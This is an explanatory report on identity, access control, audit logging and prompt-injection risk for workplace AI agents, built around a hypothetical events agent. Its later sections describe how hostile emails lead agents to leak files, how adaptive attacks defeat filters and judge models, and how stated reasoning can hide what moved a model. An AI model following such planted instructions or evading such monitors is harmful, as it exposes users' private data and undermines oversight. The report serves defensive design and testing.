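Somebody still has to remember to revoke an agent's access. With an expiry date, access ends unless somebody renews it. This fits another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, *fail-safe defaults*, under which a system denies access unless there is a reason to permit it. But an agent may stop halfway through a job because its permission to use a folder expired overnight. Expiry also doesn't erase anything the agent has already copied into its memory.

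Accumulated access is hardest to sort out when the named owner leaves. With delegated access, closing an employee's account normally cuts off the assistant using it. An agent with its own account keeps running, which is useful for the team, but the remaining staff may not know why it can open the finance folder. A new owner who inherits 300 shared documents may leave them all shared for fear of breaking something. The former owner still knows the agent's address and roughly what it can open, which is a risk if the agent accepts outside mail.

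South recommends handling changes of ownership through the systems that companies already use to manage employees' accounts. Many of these systems use System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM), a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across several applications. A draft extension would give agents their own SCIM entries, with named owners. When a company retires an agent, South wants its identifier removed from every access list, because leftover permissions could be used to regain access. Revoking the agent's current token wouldn't be enough, since the account could still obtain another.

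### Permission for a single job

The separate account looks especially good in the comparison between 5,000 files and 120 because the manager gave her assistant access to everything she had. Delegation can be much narrower. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system with three linked tokens. The first identifies the user and the second identifies the agent. The user signs the third, a *delegation token*, to authorise that agent to act for them. This token can limit what the agent may do, and it should include an expiry time or a way to revoke it.

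A service that receives the agent's request checks that the delegation token refers to a valid user and a valid agent, then applies the token's limits. For Ana's job, the token might permit changes to the planning document until six o'clock. An attacker who manipulated the agent through a hostile email could then use the token to change only that document, and only until six.

South and colleagues want these limits written as exact rules about files and other resources, enforced by ordinary software. The rules would still hold if an email tricked the model. Users could describe what they want in everyday language, and a model could translate the description into formal rules for them to check, but they may miss mistakes in the translation.

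Ana may also not know in advance which documents a job will require. Correcting a venue takes one, but finding out why this year's event costs more than last year's might take forty. She could issue a broad token, but that brings back much of the original risk. Or the agent could ask her about each file, but South and colleagues warn that this can lead to "prompt fatigue", where people approve requests without reading them. Their system may also require separate sign-ins for different services, and the company that handles those sign-ins could track what each agent does.

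A standing account is more practical for work that continues when nobody is signed in. *Gemini Enterprise for the agentic task force* (Gholami, 2026) announced Google agents that can work for days at a time. South gives the example of an agent that prepares for a new employee's arrival by ordering equipment, creating an entry in the personnel system and arranging benefits. This can take weeks, and a token tied to one person's session would expire before the agent finished. A lasting identity solves that problem but makes the agent a valuable target, because anyone who takes control of it can act in several systems for a long time. A token that renews without anyone's approval carries much the same risk.

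A company could combine the two approaches by giving the agent its own account and mailbox but almost no access to files. Each request would come with a temporary permission from the person making it. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a related system for agents and human representatives. Its software checks an agent's authority against the same company record that governs human delegates, confirms that the authority is current, and issues a credential that works only once. Temporary permissions would prevent much of the build-up of access, but somebody would still have to authorise a job that began with an outsider's email at midnight.

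### Nadella's case for treating models as insiders

Two days after Google's announcement, Microsoft's chief executive argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies should treat AI models as insider risks, as they do employees with powerful access (Nadella, 2026). He reasons that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, and he doesn't assume that models are malicious. Engineers could usually trace older software's behaviour to particular code, but they can't yet explain a model's behaviour in the same way.

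Nadella recommends measures that companies already use for people, such as separate identities, limited privileges and activity records. The controls on what a model can access should be outside the model, where it can't alter them. Companies should assume from the start that the model is compromised, and an authorised person should always be able to stop it during a task. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) reports that Nadella repeated the argument in Sydney in November, saying every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail.

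Nadella's argument favors giving an agent its own account over a borrowed one, but he has a commercial interest in it because Microsoft sells identity systems for agents. His essay contains no test results. The reasoning is still sound, and much of it goes back to access-control principles from the 1970s.

The comparison with employees also shows why an account isn't sufficient, since an insider can do harm with a genuine account and valid permissions. When one employee works for three teams, the company relies on that person to judge what to repeat to whom, and can discipline them for a breach. Models judged this poorly in tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues, and the threat of dismissal doesn't deter software. An agent in the same role may therefore need narrower access than a person.

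Stopping an agent during a task also has a drawback. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that withdrawing access while somebody is using a file can severely disrupt their work, but letting them finish may expose sensitive data. If an administrator stops the events agent after it has sent half the invitations for Lisbon, someone has to work out which guests have received one and send the rest by hand.

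## What an audit log under the agent's name can show

To find out which Lisbon guests have already received an invitation, the administrator could search the company's Gmail log for messages sent from the events agent's address. The search would be harder if an assistant had sent the invitations from Ana's account, because the results would also include everything she wrote herself that day.

An entry under the agent's name doesn't show who asked for the action or what text led the model to take it. After a leak, the company needs both facts to tell whether the cause was an attack, a careless request or a fault in the agent.

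### From the employee's name to the agent's

Google has been separating Gemini's activity from people's in its logs for several years. Google (2024) announced that when Gemini read Drive files to answer a query, the Drive log would record an "item content accessed" event for each file. Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) described a similar event, with a field naming the application, for messages that Gemini reads on a user's behalf.

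The problem is more serious in Workspace Studio, Google's tool for building automations called *flows*, because flows can change files and send mail. A flow acts on its owner's behalf, and according to Google's *Workspace Studio log events*, the logs of services such as Drive list the owner as the actor. If an employee named Ana built a flow to file suppliers' invoices and it misfiled one, the Drive log would list Ana. In August, Google (2026) began adding the flow's identifier and its owner's details to log entries for actions such as editing a file or sending an email, but only for newly created flows.

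Colleagues may see less than investigators do. By default, they see the names of the flow and its owner, but an administrator can choose to show only the owner, according to Google's *Manage flow attribution visibility (beta)*. Google Cloud says the logs record both the flow and the user whose authority it used under either setting.

A coworker agent's entries should list its own address as the actor, so nobody has to explain an edit they never made. Investigators can also isolate the agent's activity and learn its normal pattern. If the events agent usually opens 20 files a day, 400 in one night would stand out.

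The separate name keeps investigators from blaming Ana for something she didn't do, but it also removes a quick way to find the person who asked for it. An entry for Ana's flow can contain both the flow's name and hers, but an entry for the coworker agent may contain only the agent's, and thirty people may be giving that agent work.

### What the published fields leave out

Google's *Gmail log events* lists the fields an administrator can search. A true-or-false field shows whether an agent or flow took the action, and other fields give the agent's identifier, name and product. The descriptions of the identifier and name mention only flows, and the Studio article says Google will support additional agents later. Until then, an investigator would have to recognise a coworker agent by its address.

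When Ana emails the agent, the Gmail log records her as the sender, along with her message's unique ID. If the agent sends a file an hour later, the log entry for that message has its own ID. Gmail's list of log fields has none for the earlier message that led the agent to act, or for the person who wrote it. Requests made through Chat or a comment in a document are in other logs.

Studio's log makes it easier to connect one step with the next. Every run of a flow has a *run ID*, and the log records the start and end of each step and whether an event or a test started the run. But the agent details in the Gmail log identify the flow, not the run. If a flow ran 50 times on Tuesday, an investigator with one suspicious email would have to match it to a run by time.

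Google logs much of what Gemini opens, but the model may not receive the full text of a file that the agent opens. Google says its Workspace MCP servers return "synthesized summaries" instead of raw data, to save processing costs. The log could therefore show that the agent used a 40-page contract when the model had received only two paragraphs about it. Facts from the agent's memory may have come from a file it opened months ago. Access to a Salesforce record would appear in Salesforce's own logs, if anywhere.

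Neither the Gmail nor the Studio list has a field for the model or the prompt. These may be recorded in Google Cloud, which advertises logs of "every model call, prompt, and query" for agents on its platform. To use them, an investigator would have to match a prompt in the cloud log to an email in the Workspace log, perhaps only by time. Many Google Cloud services also don't keep detailed records of data access until an administrator turns them on, so a company should check what it is collecting before an incident.

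The approval record is the weakest of these. Studio's log has a field called "User approved", which contains either "True" or nothing. A blank could mean that somebody refused or that nobody was asked, and "True" doesn't identify who approved. That matters more for an agent that works for a whole team than for a flow, where the approver is presumably the owner.

### An incident in five log lines

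Suppose the Lisbon attendee list, with guests' phone numbers, reaches the venue one morning. The table shows simplified versions of the log entries an investigator would probably find, based on the fields Google has published. This assumes Google logs a coworker agent's activity the same way it logs other software that reads mail and files.

| Time | Log | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Gmail | Message received | Owner: events agent. Sender: the venue. Subject: "Room layout". Message ID: A |
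| 09:03 | Gmail | Message content accessed | Account: events agent. Message ID: A |
| 09:04 | Drive | Item search performed | Actor: events agent. Query: files in the Lisbon folder |
| 09:04 | Drive | Item content accessed | Actor: events agent. File: "Lisbon attendees". Owner: Ana |
| 09:06 | Gmail | Message sent | Sender: events agent. Recipient: the venue. Attachment: "Lisbon attendees". Message ID: B |

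An investigator can reconstruct the sequence of events from entries under the agent's name. The investigator knows which file the agent sent, who received it and who owned it, because Google's *Workspace audit logs* (2026) extended the owner details in entries. The Gmail log also keeps a *hash* of the attachment, a fingerprint computed from its contents. The investigator could compare this with the hash of the file in Drive to confirm that the agent had sent an exact copy. A search for everything else the agent sent that week would show whether it had sent other files. This information may be enough to warn the guests.

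A search for downloads could miss this leak because, according to Google's *Drive log events*, Drive doesn't log a download when somebody emails a file from Gmail as an attachment. If the agent had pasted the phone numbers into its reply, there would be no attachment to find. Administrators with the right product edition and privileges can read the message, but they can search its data only until it has been deleted from Trash.

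The five lines also fit two different explanations. In one, the venue's email contained a planted passage that got the agent to send the list. In the other, Ana had told the agent in Chat at 08:58 to send the venue the list as soon as the room layout arrived. The timing doesn't distinguish them, because in both the agent acts just after the venue's email. If the agent replied in the same thread, its message would normally contain a reference to message A, but that would show only which email it was answering.

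The agent's software could narrow this down by assigning a number when a job begins, recording what started the job, and attaching the number to every later search, file access and email. Engineers call this record a *trace*. Each step usually also has its own number and the number of the step that started it, so software can draw the job as a tree. If the trace began with Ana's Chat message, the investigator would know to ask her.

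But Ana may have asked the agent only to check that the new layout had enough seats, and the email could still have made that job go wrong. To find out, the investigator needs the prompt, which shows her words and the venue's text as the model received them. The original message is useful too, because the agent's software may have converted its formatting or dropped parts before building the prompt. For example, white text on a white background looks ordinary in a prompt, and only the original shows that somebody tried to hide it from human readers.

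The investigator should also search further back than the seven days Google's log pages show by default. Clark says agents on Google's platform can run continuously for up to seven days, so the email that started a long job could be just outside the default view by the time anyone noticed the result.

### Longer chains

The venue incident involved one agent and, as far as anyone could tell from the log, one model, but the Gemini agent may use several of each. Google Cloud recommends using its most capable models for planning and passing routine tasks to sub-agents that run on lighter models.

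For the Lisbon job, a main agent on Argon might ask a sub-agent on Gemini Flash to summarise 60 emails from the venue, ask another on Claude to draft a reply, and then send the reply itself. The Gmail log would contain one line recording that the events agent had sent a message, but the reason for it could be in any of the three agents' prompts.

Suppose a planted passage misleads the Flash sub-agent into writing in its summary that Ana has approved sending the attendee list. The main agent receives the summary without the passage. An investigator who reads only the main agent's prompt would see an apparently reasonable decision based on a false summary. To find the cause, the investigator would also have to follow the trace back to the sub-agent and read its prompt.

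Temporary sub-agents make this harder if their records disappear with them. Giving each one its own identity would help only if the log also recorded which agent had started it. OAuth's token exchange standard lets a token record this by naming the program now acting and, nested inside that entry, the programs that acted before it. The nested names show how authority passed from one program to the next, but the token doesn't contain the instructions the programs exchanged.

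The agent's name doesn't identify the model either. Google Cloud advertises that customers can swap models while keeping an agent's "identity policies intact." This saves them from rebuilding the agent's permissions for each new model, but it also means the same agent could run on Gemini on Monday and on Claude on Tuesday under one name. Unless the log records the model and version for every call, the company won't know which model to test after an incident, or whether the same model was involved in a similar incident last month.

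### Proof of who acted, and evidence of why

Google describes the records from its Agent Identity system as *non-repudiable*, meaning that nobody can plausibly deny them later. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* presents these identities as their own type, distinct from human ones. A service can record the agent's SPIFFE identity with each request. The company can then be confident that this agent, and no other program, made the request, as long as nobody has stolen the agent's private key, taken over its runtime or altered the log.

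A reliable log would settle some disputes. If an employee claimed that the agent had deleted a folder, the log could show that the request came from the employee's own account. It wouldn't settle the Lisbon incident, because in both stories the real agent sent the list with a valid credential.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* quotes Kurian's promise that agent IDs would map back to "defined authorization policies that are traceable and auditable." An investigator could use those policies to learn why a system allowed a request, for instance because a rule lets the events agent email approved suppliers. Even a perfectly enforced policy may not explain why the model made the request.

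Traces come closer to explaining why an agent acted. Clark describes a service called Agent Observability that shows companies an agent's reasoning and tool use. If the agent wrote that it was sending the list because the venue had asked for it, the investigator would have a strong lead. The written reasoning would not be conclusive, because a model can leave out something that influenced it or give a tidier account than the truth.

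A better test is to run the job again in a closed copy of the system, with and without the suspicious passage. Models can respond differently to the same prompt, so one run of each isn't enough. If the agent sent the list in nine runs out of ten with the passage and in none out of ten without it, the passage almost certainly caused the agent to send it. The test requires the full prompt, the results the tools returned and the same version of the model, so a company that kept only the agent's name couldn't run it.

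### Proposals for identifying agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for individual *instances* of AI systems, such as a particular chat session. It compares them to aircraft identifiers, which can pick out a particular Boeing 747 and lead to information about others of the same type. People dealing with an AI system could use its ID to check, for example, whether it has a safety certification, and an investigator could use it to find out whom to question after an incident.

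An instance ID is more precise than an email address, which covers every job the agent does. An ID for the Lisbon job would work much like the request number in a trace, except that people outside the company could use it too. If the venue received a list of strangers' phone numbers, it could quote the ID to the company, which could then go straight to the right job. According to the proposal, IDs are most justified where a system could have a large effect, for instance by making payments or contacting real people. A coworker agent does the latter when it emails suppliers.

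The IDs would have to be hard to forge, and someone would have to keep the information behind them accurate. An ID that leads to a former employee's name is of little use when someone urgently needs to reach the person responsible. Outsiders also shouldn't be able to use an ID to learn which employee made a request, so the company would need to show them less than its own investigators see.

In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invited comments until early April. The paper proposes a project to demonstrate how companies could apply existing identity standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, to agents. It includes questions about how to log an agent's actions and intent in a way that resists tampering, and how to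 tie those actions back to a human's authorisation.

Those questions cover much of what is missing from the five log lines. The link to a human's authorisation is much easier to establish than intent, because software can create an exact record of it when Ana makes her request. A tamper-proof copy of a model's stated reasons proves only that the model produced those words, not why the agent acted. The concept paper sets no requirements, so a company buying a coworker agent can't hold Google to it.

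### The privacy cost of keeping prompts

The records that would explain the Lisbon incident are also the most intrusive. A prompt can contain whole emails, parts of contracts and a colleague's remarks about their health. The software resends the accumulated text to the model at each step, so one email may be copied into many prompts. An agent that handles 200 messages a day, with ten model calls per message and 5,000 words per call, would produce 10 million words of prompts daily.

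Anyone who can search that log may be able to read material they couldn't open in Drive. An administrator with no access to the salary folder might find its contents in a logged prompt. The log then undermines least privilege, even if the agent's permissions are narrow, and becomes an attractive target for thieves.

Employees may also misjudge what their company keeps. Bonggolto (2026), in *Google just made it harder to ditch the Gemini paper trail at work*, reported that administrators could now control whether employees may delete Gemini conversations or have temporary ones. Even where deletion is allowed, retention rules in Vault, Google's archive for legal and compliance records, override it. This protects evidence, but an employee who deletes an embarrassing question may not realise that the company still has it. The Lisbon venue, which only emailed a room layout, has even less reason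 to expect that its words will be stored in a prompt log.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines identifiers, live monitoring and activity logs, and notes that how intrusive each one is depends on how much it reveals. A company could keep a short record of every job, containing the request number, the requester, the model and the IDs of the messages and file versions used. It could keep full prompts only for jobs that send something outside the company or change who can open a file, and delete them after a few months. The short record is much less sensitive, but it depends on the original messages and files. If somebody deletes the venue's email, a reviewer can't use its message ID to look up what it said.

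In Google's investigation tool, a company can restrict the viewing of message content to certain administrators, require them to give a reason, and require a second person to review bulk actions. Prompt logs need similar protection wherever the company stores them. Google Cloud also advertises "Zero-Data Retention", which generally means the provider doesn't keep prompts after processing them. A company that chooses it may hold the only copy of the prompt behind an incident, or there may be no copy if the company never turned on its own logging.

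## Experiments on instructions hidden in email

Before a company lets outsiders email its agent, it needs some idea of how often a hostile email will work. There is no public test of the Gemini coworker agent, so the closest evidence comes from tests on simulated email assistants and from figures that AI companies publish about their models.

Most of these tests report an *attack success rate*, but they don't all count the same thing. Suppose testers try ten hostile messages in each of 100 simulated offices, and five of the 1,000 messages work. The rate per attempt is 0.5%, but if the five successes were in different offices, the rate per office is 5%. Someone comparing two models could easily mistake one kind of rate for the other.

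### A contest against a simulated assistant

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest, organised largely by Microsoft researchers. Of the experiments, its setup is the most like a coworker agent's mailbox. The organisers built a simulated assistant that could read a user's mail and send messages. Each contestant wrote an email, which the organisers added to a mailbox of ordinary ones. A simulated user then asked the assistant to summarise recent mail or answer a question about a project.

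The user never asked the assistant to send anything. A contestant succeeded if the assistant still sent an email with specified contents to a specified address, and no defence detected the attack. On the hardest level, the contents had to include a profit forecast from someone else's email, making it a small version of the Lisbon leak.

The organisers told contestants how the assistant selected emails and how each defence worked, but didn't reveal the system's standing instructions or the exact name of its email tool. Contestants couldn't see the assistant's replies, but the website showed them which steps of an attack had succeeded. They could keep trying without penalty, and the best teams won money.

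In the main phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, contestants submitted 370,724 emails. Roughly 24,400 of them led the model to issue exactly the command the contestant wanted, but the defences caught about 21,400 of those. The remaining 3,000 or so, less than 1% of all submissions, succeeded.

Contestants also faced a trade-off, because wording subtle enough to get past a filter is often too subtle to redirect the model. The model tried to send an email in about 19% of the cases that a defence detected, but only 4% of those that went undetected.

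The success rate per email depends partly on how many bad attempts people make, so Abdelnabi and colleagues also counted the teams that eventually succeeded. On the hardest level, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the assistant's model, 60% of the teams that tried got past a text classifier, a program that looks for signs of an attack in the wording. 32% got past a second language model acting as a judge, and 17% got past all the defences combined. Across the four levels, successful teams made an average of 89 failed attempts before first getting past the classifier and 506 before first getting past the judge.

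The organisers then strengthened the defences and ran a second phase in March and April 2025. None of its 90,916 submissions beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences in place. This is good evidence that layers of defence help, but the organisers changed several at once, so they couldn't tell which changes mattered most.

A coworker agent like Ana's is harder to protect in one respect, because it is supposed to answer mail. The contest's user wanted only a summary or an answer, so any outgoing email was a clear sign of trouble. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that future defences should consider whether an instruction in an email is meant for the user or for the assistant, but this distinction is much less useful for an agent that takes its instructions by email.

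False alarms are therefore likely to be a bigger problem than they were in the contest. The organisers set the classifiers to flag fewer than 5% of harmless test emails. At 5%, the classifiers would hold back ten messages a day from an agent that receives 200 legitimate ones. After the contest, the organisers used a stricter threshold that produced no false alarms on their harmless examples, but the text classifiers then caught only 60% to 68% of the main phase's working attacks. The judge caught 99.4% with no false alarms, but it might do worse on a mailbox full of genuine requests to an agent.

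### Old attacks on newer models

The contest's models are now old, so the researchers replayed its emails against later ones. The attacks worked 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and about 23% on GPT-5 with high reasoning. These rates are per message, and the models ran without the contest's detection filters. Nobody had adapted the emails to the newer models.

The researchers also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks using techniques from the contest. Of these, 90 (18%) worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 (2%) worked on GPT-5.2. The researchers did not try to improve the attacks that failed, so a persistent attacker would probably succeed more often.

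GPT-5.4-mini fell for nine times as many attacks as GPT-5.2, despite its higher version number. Neither is a Google model, and Gemini Flash may be more resistant, but the Gemini agent could give a short email to Flash instead of Argon.

Attacks written for email also worked on office tasks involving calendars and files, both of which a coworker agent has. The researchers used a language model to rewrite successful contest entries to target these other tasks. On GPT-4o, 45% of the rewritten attacks got an agent to delete a calendar event, and 28% got it to upload a file to an attacker's server.

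### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Google researchers tested Gemini against this kind of attack in 2025. They simulated an agent that could read and send email and gave it private details about a user. Programs wrote emails meant to make the agent send out those details, and revised the emails based on the results. The researchers also trained Gemini on such attacks and then attacked the trained model again. The second round is necessary because a model may learn to resist only the attacks it was trained on.

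Google says this training "significantly enhanced" the defences of its Gemini 2.5 models. It added other protections because it didn't expect training to be enough. Gemini 2.5 is two generations behind Argon, so the work is better evidence of Google's methods than of how well the agent now resists hidden instructions.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a broader study, gave attackers the same chance to adapt. It tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and *jailbreaks*, in which users try to get a model to break its developer's rules. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. In the original tests of most of these defences, attack success rates were close to zero, but those tests usually used fixed lists of known attacks.

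Nasr and colleagues used programs that propose an attack, try it on the defended model, score the result and change the most promising versions. They put no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken rather than how much computing power that would take. They also ran a contest with more than 500 people. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. The attackers could revise their messages repeatedly, so these figures are much closer to the success rate of a persistent attacker than to that of a single email.

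Attack success rates against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, varied widely with the test method. The reported rate was 2% on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a common benchmark for agents that use office tools. It was 32% when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed emails from their contest, and 96% when Nasr and colleagues used attacks on AgentDojo that adapted to the model.

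One of the 12 defences, Model Armor, is part of Google's current platform as the filter in Agent Gateway. In the test it protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, and adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. But the attacking program received Model Armor's verdict and confidence score after each attempt, which someone emailing a company's agent wouldn't normally see. Google may also have improved the filter since 2025. The result is good reason not to rely on Model Armor alone, but it doesn't measure how often the filter would miss hidden instructions in a stranger's email today.

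Many of the successful messages looked like routine office procedure and presented the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task. A filter strict enough to stop them would also stop a lot of legitimate mail. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against careless or opportunistic attackers, who may send most of the hostile mail an ordinary company receives.

People were still better than the programs at finding weaknesses. On a selected set of tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time. An automated test that finds no weaknesses is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a serious attempt by skilled people that finds none, though they can miss weaknesses too.

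### Figures for current models

Customers can choose Claude for the Gemini agent, so Anthropic's prompt injection results are relevant here. Anthropic publishes them in its *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. In The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives figures for a 2026 model. VentureBeat covered the system card for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and later the one for Opus 4.8.

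| Claude model | Test | What the rate counts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | One attempt | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | At least one success in 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | At least one success in 100 attempts | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Using a computer's screen, no safeguards | One attempt | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Using a computer's screen, no safeguards | At least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% |
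| Opus 4.6 | Using a computer's screen, with safeguards | At least one success in 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Web browser, no safeguards | Each attempt | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Web browser, with safeguards | Each attempt | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | At least one success in 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan | At least one success in 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Web browser, in Anthropic's software | 129 test scenarios | 0% |

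The results for Opus 5 are a real improvement, even allowing for the limits of the tests. But zero successes in 129 scenarios doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If it were 2.3%, testers would still see no successes in 129 independent scenarios about 5% of the time.

The setting can affect whether an attack succeeds as much as the model does. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but attackers usually succeeded within 200 attempts when it was working through a computer's screen. A coworker agent that reads mail through a Gmail tool works in a different setting from either of these, so neither result applies to it directly.

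The rates measured with safeguards may be misleading for a company that uses Claude through Google. In the Opus 4.8 browser test, Anthropic's safeguards cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.5%, but those safeguards are part of Anthropic's own product. When the same model works inside the Gemini agent, it runs within Google's software, and Google's filters may catch more attacks or fewer.

The quality of a filter can greatly affect how often attacks succeed. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in its Chrome extension, an attacker that tried and combined known techniques succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone. The old safeguards reduced this to 7.6%, and the improved ones to 1.4%.

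Anthropic has newer models than Opus 5. Its November 2026 system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also has a section on prompt injection in agents. A company should check which Claude version its agent uses before relying on any row of the table.

None of these rates applies to Argon. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers model training, safeguards while the model is running, and monitoring after launch. To compare Argon with Claude, a company would need rates from the same attacks, with the same number of attempts and similar safeguards.

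### Why half a percent can be too much

The 0.5% for Opus 4.8 sounds negligible, and for one email it nearly is. But an open mailbox accepts as many messages as people care to send. If each hostile message works with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one works is therefore

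1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each hostile message independently has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is about 63%. The chance passes 50% at the 139th message. Ordinary emails from suppliers don't add to this risk. An events agent might take years to receive 200 hostile messages by chance, but one person with a script could send them in an afternoon.

The formula's result also depends on whether a published rate is for one attempt or several. Opus 5's 2.0% on the Gray Swan benchmark is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the rate for each would be about 0.13%, and an attacker who sent 200 messages would have a 24% chance of at least one success. Someone who mistook the 2.0% for a rate per message would calculate 98%.

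The published figures show that real attempts aren't independent. At a 4.7% success rate per attempt, the formula predicts that an attacker would beat Opus 4.5 within ten attempts 38% of the time and within 100 attempts 99% of the time. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. For Opus 4.6, the formula predicts almost certain success within 200 attempts, but more than a fifth of the attacks without safeguards still failed.

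A likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. If half of an agent's jobs are completely safe and each hostile message has a 1% chance of succeeding against any of the others, the average is still 0.5%. But after 200 messages aimed at one randomly chosen job, the chance of success is only about 43%, because half the jobs are safe however many messages arrive. In general, the formula overstates the risk if the odds differ between jobs but stay fixed within each one.

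Similar messages also tend to fail together, so sending the same email 200 times improves an attacker's chances less than sending 200 different emails would. Likewise, one email sent to 200 companies whose agents run on the same model might fail everywhere, but if it works on one agent, it may well work on many others. A success rate averaged over companies would not show that possibility.

However, learning increases the risk. Teams in Microsoft's contest often failed many times, found a method that worked and then reused it on other levels, so after the first success their earlier average was a poor guide to their next attempt. The contest deliberately hid the assistant's replies, but a coworker agent may reply to an attacker. That could help the attacker learn, because a reply can show how the agent interpreted the message.

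An administrator who notices a strange message can also block the sender, and Google can update a filter for every customer at once. The 63% is therefore only a rough guide. It shows that a rate of 0.5% per message is too high to ignore when an attacker can keep trying, but it can't be used to predict when a particular agent will fail.

### From the laboratory to Ana's mailbox

The Gemini agent has protections that tests of a model alone leave out. Google says it has built several into Gemini, including classifiers that look for injected instructions, reminders that keep the model on the user's task, and the removal of suspicious links. Gemini can also ask the user to confirm an action, but the coworker agent may have no user at a screen to ask. Google described these protections for Gemini generally, before it launched the coworker agent.

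An agent's permissions also affect what an attacker gains. The contest counted an attack as a success when the assistant sent the required email, regardless of how much harm a real version of that email would have done.

It is harder to estimate how much effort real attackers would make. Contestants had detailed information, prize money and no fear of prosecution. A criminal might give up after five emails and try an ordinary fake invoice instead, or might spend weeks on one company with valuable files. AI models can now write hundreds of variations cheaply, as GPT-5.4 did in the contest researchers' test. Getting through the 506 failures that an average successful team had against the judge may therefore take an attacker much less effort than it did in early 2025.

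A company can get more relevant evidence by testing its own agent. It could send harmless hidden requests, such as the one for a joke about soup, from an outside address with its real filters and permissions in place. It should vary the wording and record every attempt, including the failures. If none of 200 independent attempts worked, the true success rate for messages of that kind could still be as high as about 1.5%, and a skilled attacker would look for other kinds that work.

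## Designs that limit the harm of a hostile email

A company that can't stop every hostile email from misleading its agent can still limit the harm. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", described three conditions that together let an attacker steal data this way. The agent has access to private data, it reads text that an attacker could have written, and it can send information out. Willison advises people who assemble their own agents to avoid combining all three.

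A coworker agent can easily meet all three conditions. It receives email from strangers, sends email out, and can read private data in any folder shared with it. Even without shared folders, it has whatever colleagues have emailed it.

Data can also leave by routes other than email. If the agent can load an image from the web, an attacker may be able to make it request a web address that contains a guest's phone number, then read the number in the web server's records. A link that a person clicks can carry data in the same way. A company that turns off outgoing mail therefore has to check what else the agent can contact.

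### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also covers attacks that do damage without stealing anything, such as deleting a calendar event. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a job needs all three, the agent shouldn't work unsupervised. In practice this usually means that a person approves its actions.

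Meta's main example is an email assistant that receives spam with instructions to forward the user's private mail. Meta's remedies would also work for the events agent. It could accept mail only from trusted senders and keep its access to files and its ability to send. It could accept mail from anyone but have no access to private files. Or it could accept outside mail and have access to private files, but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

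An agent can also switch between these arrangements during a job, as long as it can't switch back. The events agent might read the venue's email, lose its ability to send, and only then open the planning folder. It would then leave a draft for Ana.

Memory makes the rule harder to apply to a coworker agent. Meta treats a context window with no earlier text in it as a new session. But the Gemini agent keeps memories between jobs, so a hostile passage that it stored on Monday could influence a job on Tuesday that involved no outside mail. The company would have to treat the memory as untrustworthy input too, unless the software recorded where each memory came from.

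Meta acknowledges that a design can follow the rule and still fail, for instance if a user blindly confirms a warning. It also says human approval fits poorly with background work, which is much of what a coworker agent is for.

### A plan that the email can't change

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published a more ambitious design called CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning). It lets an agent use untrusted text and private data in the same job, but controls how one can affect the other. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains it with a request to send a document to someone whose address is in some meeting notes. In a Lisbon version of this example, Ana asks the agent to send the seating plan to the venue's manager and says the manager's address is in the notes.

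A *privileged* model reads only Ana's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, with steps to open the notes, find the address, fetch the seating plan and send it. Since this model never reads the notes, a hostile sentence in them can't add a step to fetch the attendee list.

Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program. It calls a second, *quarantined* model to find the address in the notes. This model has no tools and can return only the kind of value the program specifies, in this case an email address.

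The model that reads the notes can still return the wrong address. If an attacker has planted a different address in the notes, the agent will follow the correct steps but send the seating plan to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this weakness in the split between two models, which Willison had proposed in 2023.

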